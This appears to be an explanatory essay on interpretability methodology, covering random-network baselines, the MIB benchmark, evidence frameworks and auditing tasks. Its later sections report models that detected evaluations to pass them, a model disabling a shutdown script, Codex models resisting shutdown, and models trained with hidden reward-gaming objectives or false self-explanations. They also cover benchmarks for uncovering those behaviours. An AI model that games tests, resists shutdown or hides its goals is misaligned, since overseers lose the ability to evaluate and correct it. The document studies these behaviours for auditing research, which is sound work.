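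where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's answer to query $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's. A probe's accuracy fits this scheme, and so does IIA, which is 1 minus the error when the queries are interchange interventions. For $x^3$, the slope of 0.6 is the best answer if the queries are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the candidates are straight lines and the error is squared distance. Once someone has fixed all three choices, the lowest possible error is a fact about the network, although several explanations may reach it. Researchers can still choose queries that favour the explanation they like, and the paper only asks them to report the choice.

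It also asks them to run the same analysis on random networks. If $B$ random networks give scores $T_b$ and the trained one gives $T$, the chance of a score this high from a random network is estimated as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, $\hat{p}$ is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained one, and about 0.08 if seven do.

Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, a widely studied language model. But at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Random layers preserve much of the information already in the words, so a probe can succeed even if the network has computed nothing useful.

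A second experiment shows that a real finding can hold up when trained layers are compared with randomised ones. Researchers had reported that language models represent where places are. In a small model called Pythia-160M, a probe on the initial word embeddings already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates. Passing the embeddings through randomised layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than the randomised ones. The model had therefore learned some geography beyond what was in its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

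This control can't settle every dispute. In the network with two copies of $X$, circuits $A$ and $B$ could both beat any number of random networks, and the teams would still disagree.

*The Dead Salmons* discusses five other views. One is that interpretability needs better methods rather than statistics. The paper replies that many recent improvements in methods, such as limits on a probe's complexity, were statistical remedies under another name. Another view, realism, is that a network implements one particular algorithm. A realist should care even more about identifiability, because she needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

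A third view, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope is right, is that we can use simplicity and other explanatory virtues to choose between explanations that fit equally well. The paper accepts these virtues as ways to narrow the candidates, but they can't break a tie between $A$ and $B$. Bordt and colleagues (2025) would treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, with no causal claims. That works for claims about what a layer's activations predict, but not for claims that a component carries out a step.

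The last view, a pragmatic one, judges explanations by whether they are useful. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model may not care which of two equivalent circuits she has, and Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable. But she would still need a baseline to know whether the circuit was what helped. The framework isn't meant for exploratory work or studies of what people understand, so it is too narrow to be a general standard for explainable AI.

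### Sorting a disagreement

These results suggest an order in which to investigate a conflict between two explanations:

1. Write down the queries, candidates and error measure behind each one. If they differ, test each explanation on its own terms. If both pass, they answer different questions.
2. If the question is the same, rerun both methods with new seeds and resampled data, and on random networks. If a method disagrees with itself as much as with its rival, or does no better than on random networks, the conflict may be only noise.
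3. If both results are stable, find an experiment for which they predict different outcomes, and run it. An explanation that predicts the wrong outcome is in error, and that can be true of both.
4. If no available experiment separates them, the evidence underdetermines the answer. Report every explanation that survives, and describe the kind of experiment that could decide between them.

The two Llama circuits with three connections in common came from searches that differed in two settings. The first search replaced activations with their average and added up the scores across prompts, while the second used activations from a corrupted prompt and took the median score. A third search changed only the first one's replacement method and found 16 connections, all of them among the first search's 28, judging by the reported overlap. Most of the conflict therefore appeared when the researchers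 switched to the median, which reflects a connection's importance on a typical prompt and is little affected by a few very large scores.

That suggests the disagreement comes from a difference in the question, but the scores vary so much between prompts that it could also come from noise. Resampling the prompts under each setting would help distinguish these explanations. Whatever the result, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither fully explains what the model does.

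## What can a shared benchmark compare, and what does it leave out?

If two teams choose their own prompts, settings and error measures, both can report good scores, but the scores won't show whose method is better. A shared benchmark fixes most of these choices for them. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have compared rival approaches this way for decades, often without agreeing on why any of them worked.

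### Ranking without a shared theory

In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave students one summer to build a significant part of an artificial visual system. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded much of the AI research at the time and saw many such promises fail. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recall showing off their systems in small demonstrations that people judged by eye. One described the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

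DARPA wanted something firmer, and in the late 1980s it adopted the common task framework. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace modern benchmarks back to it and list their four parts:

- a precise prediction problem, such as naming the digit in a small picture;
- a public dataset for building models, with separate data for evaluating them;
- a measure of performance, such as the share of correct answers;
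- a public leaderboard.

Scoring a shared benchmark requires only each entrant's predictions and the right answers, so one team can write rules by hand while another trains a neural network, and they don't have to agree about what vision or language is. Testing on unseen data stops a team from winning by memorising.

A shared benchmark helped deep learning win over people who distrusted it. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson remembers a lot of stigma around the approach. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. Wilson thinks people began to change their minds only after they saw striking results on a test they already understood.

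A shared interpretability benchmark needs a source of right answers other than human labelling, which ImageNet used for its photographs. People can't label a language model with the correct explanation of its behaviour, because finding that explanation is the whole task.

### How MIB scores a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that gets its answers from interventions. The team included people from both sides of the old divide, among them Yonatan Belinkov, Atticus Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe. They chose four tasks:

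- completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary";
- adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt has already stated;
- answering multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, from a dataset called ARC.

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers had already studied the first two tasks heavily. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because few or no MI researchers had studied them, so that entrants couldn't only refine their methods on familiar examples. The benchmark covers four language models, from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and a fifth model that the team trained to contain a known circuit. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 small completes the sentences about names but fails at nearly everything else.

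The first of MIB's two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, and the scorer replaces every activation outside the circuit with its value on the counterfactual. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model prefers the original prompt's answer to the counterfactual's. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ in network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

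where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every activation replaced. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 4, the empty circuit prefers "John" by 4, and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 2. Then $f$ is $6/8$, or 0.75.

A method can usually raise this number by including more of the model, so Mueller and colleagues don't score a single circuit. They ask each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against the share $k$ of connections kept. Two scores summarise the curve:

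$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and zero is best. Both are needed because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want to find the parts that help a model do the task, while others want to find every part that affects its performance, including those that make it worse.

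A cut-down example with three sizes shows the difference.

| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If we join the points with straight lines and ignore everything below 10 per cent, CPR is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.1 = 0.91$ and CMD is $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.17$. The middle circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, presumably because it omits parts that push against that answer. This stronger effect improves CPR but worsens CMD.

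By the same arithmetic, a method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model has a CMD of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, which explains why random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, because those with up to 5 per cent of the connections account for only a twentieth of the area. A method that recovers nothing below that size and everything from that size up would have a CMD of about 0.03, which is as good as the leading scores on the names task. CMD therefore separates good methods from bad ones, but it can't show which of the good ones finds a circuit small enough to understand.

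EAP-IG-inputs did best overall. Like related methods, it estimates the effect of patching a connection by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient, which avoids running the model once for every connection. A gradient at a single point can mislead, so this version uses gradients at several points between the original and counterfactual inputs. That idea comes from Integrated Gradients, an attribution method from explainable AI (XAI), so the leading circuit method builds partly on XAI work. Its CMD was at most 0.04 in all four language models on the names task, but 0.22 on the harder half of the science questions.

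Patching every connection exactly, which the gradient methods approximate, had a CMD of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, a model with half a billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the CMD was higher in Qwen 2.5 because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many at once.

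### How MIB scores a variable

The second track uses causal abstraction. The organisers specify an algorithm, and an entrant identifies where the network represents one of the algorithm's variables. For addition, the variable is the carried digit. The base input might be $17 + 25$, which carries a 1, and the counterfactual $30 + 47$, which doesn't. If the entrant has found the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. On the names task, the organisers instead compare the size of the model's preference with the algorithm's prediction.

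For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth of A, B, C and D in the base prompt, and second of Q, R, S and T in the counterfactual. Replacing the base prompt's position with the counterfactual's should give B, and replacing its letter should give R. A method that copies everything across will give R both times.

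Mueller and colleagues tried five ways of dividing an activation into "features", here meaning the coordinates that an entrant may swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions by training on the swaps. Three others use neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or sparse autoencoder (SAE) units as fixed coordinates, and train on the swaps only to choose which ones to include. The fifth swaps the whole vector. The table gives some of the results, as percentages averaged over layers.

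| Features | Answer's position, colour questions, Gemma 2 | Answer's position, science questions, Llama 3.1 | A city's continent, Llama 3.1 | The carried one, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 | 74 | 75 | 54 |
| Neurons | 63 | 69 | 68 | 47 |
| Principal components | 52 | 72 | 62 | 37 |
| SAE units | 51 | 55 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 44 | 47 | 53 | 35 |

DAS had the best average nearly everywhere. SAE units averaged 1 to 14 points below neurons in all 16 comparisons. The SAEs were publicly available ones that other teams had trained on general text, so the result doesn't cover every SAE that someone could train. SAEs may split one variable over several units, but that wouldn't explain the gap, because the selection step could include as many units as it needed.

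At the best single layer, swapping the whole vector reached 100 per cent for the answer's letter in several models, because a swap that moves everything also moves the letter. Every method scored at chance for the carried one in Gemma 2, and Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of it in Llama 3.1. The models may have no such variable, or they may encode it non-linearly.

### What competition added

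*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a shared task. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for finding variables. Arad and Belinkov were also on one of the circuit teams, so the scorers weren't fully neutral, although every team had to submit its work to the same private test.

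Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from three gradient methods and a slower method that learns which connections to prune. On the private test, their hybrid compared with EAP-IG-inputs as follows:

| Model and task | CPR, EAP-IG-inputs | CPR, hybrid | CMD, EAP-IG-inputs | CMD, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 1.89 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
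| Qwen 2.5, names | 1.73 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, colour questions | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The hybrid's gain is all in CPR. Its CPR of 2.43 means its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 small does, averaged over circuit sizes. They are good at the task, but they don't describe the model any better than the baseline's circuits did. The summary by Arad and colleagues makes the hybrid look stronger on CMD by reporting a fall from 0.08 to 0.04 on the colour questions. But the 0.08 matches the baseline's score on the public test, and Mondorf and colleagues give its score on the private test as 0.05.

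Another team resampled the training data and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign. This method had a CMD of 0.01 on the names task in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama 3.1, where EAP-IG-inputs had 0.14. A third team scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections. Its method did well on the names task in GPT-2 small (CMD 0.02) but badly on the same task in Qwen 2.5 (0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner.

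In the variable track, the entrants added non-linear steps to DAS. In Llama 3.1, this raised average accuracy from 75 to about 84 per cent for a city's continent, from 58 to about 70 for its country, and from 63 to about 72 for its language. It didn't help with the carried one in addition. Sutter and colleagues proved that sufficiently flexible maps can find variables that a network doesn't have, and the organisers ask for more checks before anyone credits these gains to the model. It is reassuring that the simpler of the two methods, which is less able to find a variable that isn't there, did about as well as the more flexible one.

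### Four sources for the right answer

Other benchmarks get their answers differently, and each source suits some schools' concepts better than others.

InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses models that contain planted circuits. Since the designers know which connections belong to the circuit, they can check a method's choices directly. Mueller and colleagues used the same idea for their fifth model and measured the chance that a method ranks a real connection above an irrelevant one. Random guessing should score about 0.5.

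| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD on the names task in Llama 3.1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors and makes no interventions, tied with the overall winner on the planted circuit but did worse than random on the real model. Exact patching scored only 0.28 on the planted circuit. The methods therefore rank differently depending on which source of right answers is used. I would not put much weight on a single planted model, and hand-designed circuits tend to be for simple tasks, but nobody can dispute what the planted circuit contains.

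RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues that MIB partly incorporates, uses facts about the world, such as that Paris is in France and in Europe and that its people speak French. A method has to change one of these attributes inside the model without changing the others. If it replaces the features for Paris's country with those for Tokyo's, the model should now answer "Japan" when asked for the country but still answer "Europe" when asked for the continent. Half the tests require a change and half don't, so swapping the whole vector gets only about half of them right. RAVEL applies causal abstraction, but it also assumes that attributes listed separately in an atlas, such as country and continent, are separate inside the model.

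SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) evaluates only sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It combines reconstruction measures with practical tests, such as whether removing certain units erases gender bias. People can use it to choose between two SAEs, but the one that scores higher may still be worse than the model's own neurons.

AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025, not the team behind the permutation proofs) tests whether a method can detect a given concept and steer a model towards it. A method doesn't need a theory of circuits or causal variables to enter, so of the four benchmarks it is the least tied to any one school. It also tests the least, since someone can steer a model successfully without knowing how it works. SAEs performed poorly there against simple steering baselines. Mueller and colleagues, who also found SAEs disappointing on a benchmark with quite different rules, cite this result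 as support.

Parameter decomposition has no obvious place in any of the four or in either track of MIB, because a piece of a weight matrix is neither a connection between two components nor a coordinate of an activation. XAI methods that score parts of the input don't fit either, although the gradients they use do well when applied to components.

### Do the rules choose the winner?

DAS learns its directions by maximising nearly the same quantity that the scorer measures, and Geiger, who shares first authorship of the benchmark, helped to invent DAS. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the advantage. They call the win unsurprising and treat DAS as a target for methods that get less help. They also say they expected counterfactual patching to beat patching with averages, because it resembles the test. The planted circuit gives this explanation a little support, since the basic gradient method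 scores higher there with averages (0.78) than with counterfactuals (0.73).

A defender can reply that many MI researchers think an explanation should predict the effects of interventions, so a method that trains for this is training for the right thing, and that the test examples are new to the method. I find this a convincing defence of the track, but the comparison with SAEs is still unequal, because someone who trains an SAE has no list of variables to aim at. Comparing SAEs with neurons is fairer, because neither was trained for the test and both went through the same selection step.

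A more serious complaint is that people use SAEs in the hope of discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas MIB's organisers name every variable in advance. In another 2025 paper, for example, Nikankin and others argue that language models solve arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics" and no general algorithm. If they are right, a researcher who understood perfectly how Llama 3.1 adds would have no variable for the carried one to submit, and improving her explanation would make it less useful on that part of the leaderboard.

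Discovery seems hard to score fairly. Organisers could plant a mechanism in a model, keep it secret and ask entrants to report what they find. That would work for any school, but it would only show that a method finds the sorts of thing people plant. Until somebody does this on a large scale, advocates of SAEs can fairly say that the benchmark doesn't test their main claim, though what it does test is still relevant. If DAS can find the position of the right answer at 93 per cent in the best layer, a dictionary that really listed the model's concepts ought to include it. SAE units reached 65 per cent in that layer.

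A dominant benchmark may also narrow the range of methods a field pursues. Koch and Peterson (2024), as reported in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), note that several approaches to machine learning, including boosting and support vector machines, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. They partly attribute this to benchmarks that suited deep learning, where more data and computing power reliably raise the score. If only record accuracy leads to a prestigious publication, researchers are safest making small improvements to methods that already work.

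Wilson's account and Koch and Peterson's cover the same years. ImageNet gave a distrusted approach a way to prove itself, and the research habits that formed around such tests then left less room for its rivals. Both could happen in interpretability. Kitcher thought that ambition would spread researchers over several methods, because those who chose a less popular method would share the prize with fewer people. That doesn't work if the prize is a place on a leaderboard that some methods can't enter. But MIB's first shared task had four teams, so it is nowhere near dominating the field. For now, the bigger problem is researchers who compare methods using only their own favourite examples.

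### What a high score supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from psychological testing, where people have long argued about what an intelligence test measures. In their view a score $M$ never supports a substantial conclusion $I$ by itself. It needs further assumptions $A$:

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

They break the reasoning into steps, each with its own conditions. The reasoning for ImageNet has three steps, which we can also try on MIB.

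The first step is to generalise from the test examples to others of the same kind. This requires enough examples, and models that haven't adapted to them. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019 by the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse but kept their ranking. MIB's private test protects it against adaptation to some extent, but the private test for the colour questions has only 50 items. On 50 independent questions, a method with a true accuracy of 80 per cent will quite often score six points too high or too low.

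The second step is to extrapolate to other benchmarks. ImageNet rankings carry over well to other collections of photographs, but the scores don't, so Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better but not about how good a model is. MIB's circuit rankings look less reliable than ImageNet's, because exact patching and path scoring did much worse on Qwen 2.5 than on GPT-2 small. DAS's lead over SAE units was much more consistent across tasks and models. No model in MIB has more than 8 billion parameters, so extending either result to the largest current systems is speculative.

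The last step, conceptualisation, goes from the benchmark to the thing people care about. ImageNet had trouble with this step because about a fifth of its photographs have more than one plausible label. The scorer therefore allowed five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as a success for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. In interpretability, Méloux and colleagues found networks with several perfect circuits, and all of them would get full marks on MIB. This is fair if the aim is to find a circuit that works, but it doesn't show that a method has found the circuit the model uses. If methods were scored against a planted circuit instead, a method that found a second working route through the network would lose marks for it.

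### Two attempts at wider criteria

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report five things about every method: whether its importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, how stable it is, whether the parts it names are causally responsible, and whether it helps people. They offer formulas for each. For example, an explanation is useful if people who have read it predict the model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately than people who haven't. None of the benchmarks described above includes a test like this, although it is close to what XAI researchers have always cared about.

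The scheme can catch errors that a single score misses. Take the small network in which nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy the input and either is enough to produce the right output. For a circuit $S$, with $M$ as average performance, two of the causal measures are

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ switched off})}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S \text{ left on})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

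The circuit with only $A$ has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, which means the network has another way to do the task. The circuit with both nodes scores 1 on each measure.

Other measures leave the researcher more freedom than they seem to. Sensitivity to settings, for example, is the gap between a method's best and worst results, divided by the average. The two Llama circuits that Méloux and colleagues found had only three connections in common, but their error rates were 19 and 20 per cent. A researcher who calculates sensitivity from those rates gets about 0.05 and can call the method stable, while one who compares the circuits themselves will call it unstable.

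Barez and colleagues also recommend different measures for different methods. They measure an SAE's completeness by how well it reconstructs activations and a circuit's by how well it recovers behaviour, so a completeness score of 0.9 for one can't be compared with 0.9 for the other. They acknowledge that their metrics aren't uniquely correct, that thresholds may be arbitrary and that running every test could be too demanding for large studies. They insist on baselines such as single neurons and random directions, which are easier to apply and would probably do more good than any of the formulas.

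Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, cast the net wider and propose five tiers of evidence, which they call TRUST:

1. The underlying model predicts well, and the explanation matches its reasoning and is relevant to a particular user.
2. Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently, ideally without knowing which are real.
3. The explanations are stable and mean the same thing to everyone who reads them.
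4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers.
5. It leads to a new prediction that someone then confirms, for instance in a laboratory.

They graded four methods. Iterative random forests (iRF) look for combinations of variables that recur in large sets of decision trees. CD-T finds circuits of attention heads, and SPEX finds words that jointly affect a language model's output. GCT generates an explanation of what makes a brain region respond, then tests it with stories written for the purpose.

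| Tier | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accurate and relevant | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Open to expert checks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Stable and clear to all | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Works on varied tasks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Leads to confirmed predictions | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

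These methods have almost nothing in common, so it is useful to see them judged by the same questions. Researchers used CD-T to explain how a model grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. Sanchez and Yu object that a circuit of attention heads is not a clinical reason, so a urologist may not know how to interpret it, a problem that MIB can't detect.

The grades deserve some suspicion. Yu co-authored all four methods, and she and Sanchez say that developing iRF inspired the framework, in which iRF ranks highest. They give no rule for telling "partial" from "robust". Part of iRF's evidence for the last tier also falls short of their own standard, which requires new experiments. In fruit flies, they count 80 per cent of 20 predicted interactions as confirmed because earlier studies had already reported them. The heart disease evidence is stronger because laboratory work confirmed four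 out of five predictions after iRF made them.

The last tier also tests something different from what most MI researchers want to find out. An experiment confirming that two genes interact shows that the model was right about biology and that the method extracted a true fact from the model. But a method might also correctly report that an image model recognises fish by the fingers holding them. The model's developers would very much want to know this, even though it contains no discovery about fish for a biologist to confirm.

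## Can practical tasks decide between schools?

MIB can't score every school's methods, and a high score on it doesn't mean that anyone can use the result. Some researchers therefore want to compare methods by what people can do with them. If the task is to find out whether a model has a hidden goal, a correct answer counts whether it came from probes, SAE units or ordinary conversation, and whatever the researcher thinks a feature is.

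### Starting from the job

The best-known statement of this view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but they were disappointed by their own and the field's progress. They now start from the goal of making the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. They tell researchers to pick a "North Star", a stepping stone towards that goal, and then a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star.

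Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to zero, because the model often recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for the concept of being evaluated, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team notes that the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it may have caused some of the 8 per cent. They doubt that this happened, but anyone who wants to rely on the figure has to rule it out, which requires some understanding of what the vector does.

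The team also advises trying the simplest method first. In one of its studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a sentence giving shutdown priority. The model always complied after that, so they never examined its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarification.

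Results from different schools are easier to compare when each school words its evidence so that others can check it without accepting that school's concepts. Google DeepMind considers "this SAE latent is causally meaningful" weaker evidence than "steering with this vector increases blackmail behavior". A researcher who doesn't believe in SAE latents can still check the second claim.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make a broader case. The team includes Saphra, Wiegreffe and Mosbach, so the idea has support well beyond the MI community. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, about something other than interpretability. They rate it by how exactly it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested that action. "This could inform safety research" does badly on both counts,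 while a method for editing facts in a model, with measured effects, does well on both. They blame three groups of barriers for the shortage of such work:

- Incentives. Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering.
- Methods. Many studies propose no action, use small models and toy tasks, or omit comparisons with other approaches. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had a reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.
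- Deployment. The techniques require expertise that outsiders lack, and most also require weights that companies keep private.

The criteria for success on a practical task depend on who uses the result. A method for changing a model should beat prompting or fine-tuning, not just other interpretability methods. It should also work across models and random seeds, and leave unrelated abilities intact. An explanation for a doctor should be understandable and stable, and it should improve the doctor's decisions. A method for regulators should make audits cheaper or allow ones that weren't possible before.

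One criterion for methods that change a model is less neutral than the rest. A method meets it if intervening on the components identified in an explanation has the predicted effect. An attribution score for a word in the prompt doesn't identify any components, so the criterion reintroduces a standard that only some schools share.

### SAEs against simple probes

DeepMind changed direction in large part because of its experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how well an SAE preserved the model's performance with a given number of active units. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what an SAE with a given amount of error could do.

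The team expected a classifier built on a few readable SAE units to rely less on accidental patterns in its training data than an ordinary probe, and so to do better on unfamiliar data. In a test they reported in March 2025, the classifiers had to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in its training data. A probe limited to about 20 SAE units did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

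Google DeepMind mentions one partial exception, a study by Nguyen and others in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data. SAEs also did poorly when researchers used them to make models forget things.

This comparison was fair because SAE researchers made the prediction and both methods were applied to the same task, but it tested only that prediction. The team still values SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as units that are active only on names the model knows facts about. It gave SAEs a lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the work going into them.

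### Looking for a planted secret

An auditing game tests whether people can find something they haven't been told to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models (the programs that score answers during training) even where it believed those scores were mistaken. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective. Three found it using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

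The successful teams had the training data as well as tools for looking inside the model, so the tools may not explain their success. Researchers at Google DeepMind admire the study but point out that a small share of the documents in that data were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of a tool from the skill of the people using it.

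In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They implanted the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models.

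The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Simple tools for prompting in unusual ways | 34.5–35.0% |
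| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| An assistant model that writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| An assistant model that gets the model to write as the user | 53.2% |
| An assistant model that gets the model to continue raw text | 58.0% |

Tools that use the model's internals did worse than the three best behavioural tools. The five internal tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but they made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

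Advocates of SAEs say that SAEs suit this sort of discovery task, so the result counts against SAEs more than their poor scores on MIB do. But the comparison is imperfect because the SAE tool showed the agent units that were active on 50 generic prompts, while the best behavioural tools wrote new prompts and could take hints from the agent. Those 50 prompts may never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in conversations about geopolitics. The simple versions of the behavioural tools were no better than chatting, so much of the gain came from the assistant model. An SAE tool with the same kind of assistant might do better.

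Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from what it saw. A low score may therefore reflect the agent's limitations as well as the tool's, and a skilled person might get more from an SAE than Haiku did.

### When the model explains itself

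An audit can also mislead by crediting a tool with finding a secret that the auditor could have learned by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate cases where the tool helps from cases where asking is enough. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten input fields. For example, one model might say yes to a risky request only when oversight is low and logging is off. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation that cited the wrong fields.

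The auditor, again a language model, saw ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten inputs. It then had to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any tool can add:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ is the model's own explanation, and $W$ is the tool's output. $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach with that information. $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the model's decision $Y$ on a new input $X$, beyond what the auditor could already work out. If the model's explanation gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. For a tool to raise accuracy by five percentage points, $I$ must be at least 0.005 nats.

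When the models gave true explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and a related method called relevance patching helped most. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the results differed because gradient scores depended on whether a field affected the decision, while the other methods' readings mostly reflected which field it was and what value it had.

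So a method from explainable AI beat the newer tools of mechanistic interpretability. The task suited attribution, since the secret was a set of input fields. Attribution would be harder to apply to a model that flatters everyone, because no particular part of the prompt is responsible. But SAEs and the logit lens did badly in both *AuditBench* and *Pando*, which used models of very different sizes and different kinds of secret, so the choice of task is less likely to explain their poor results.

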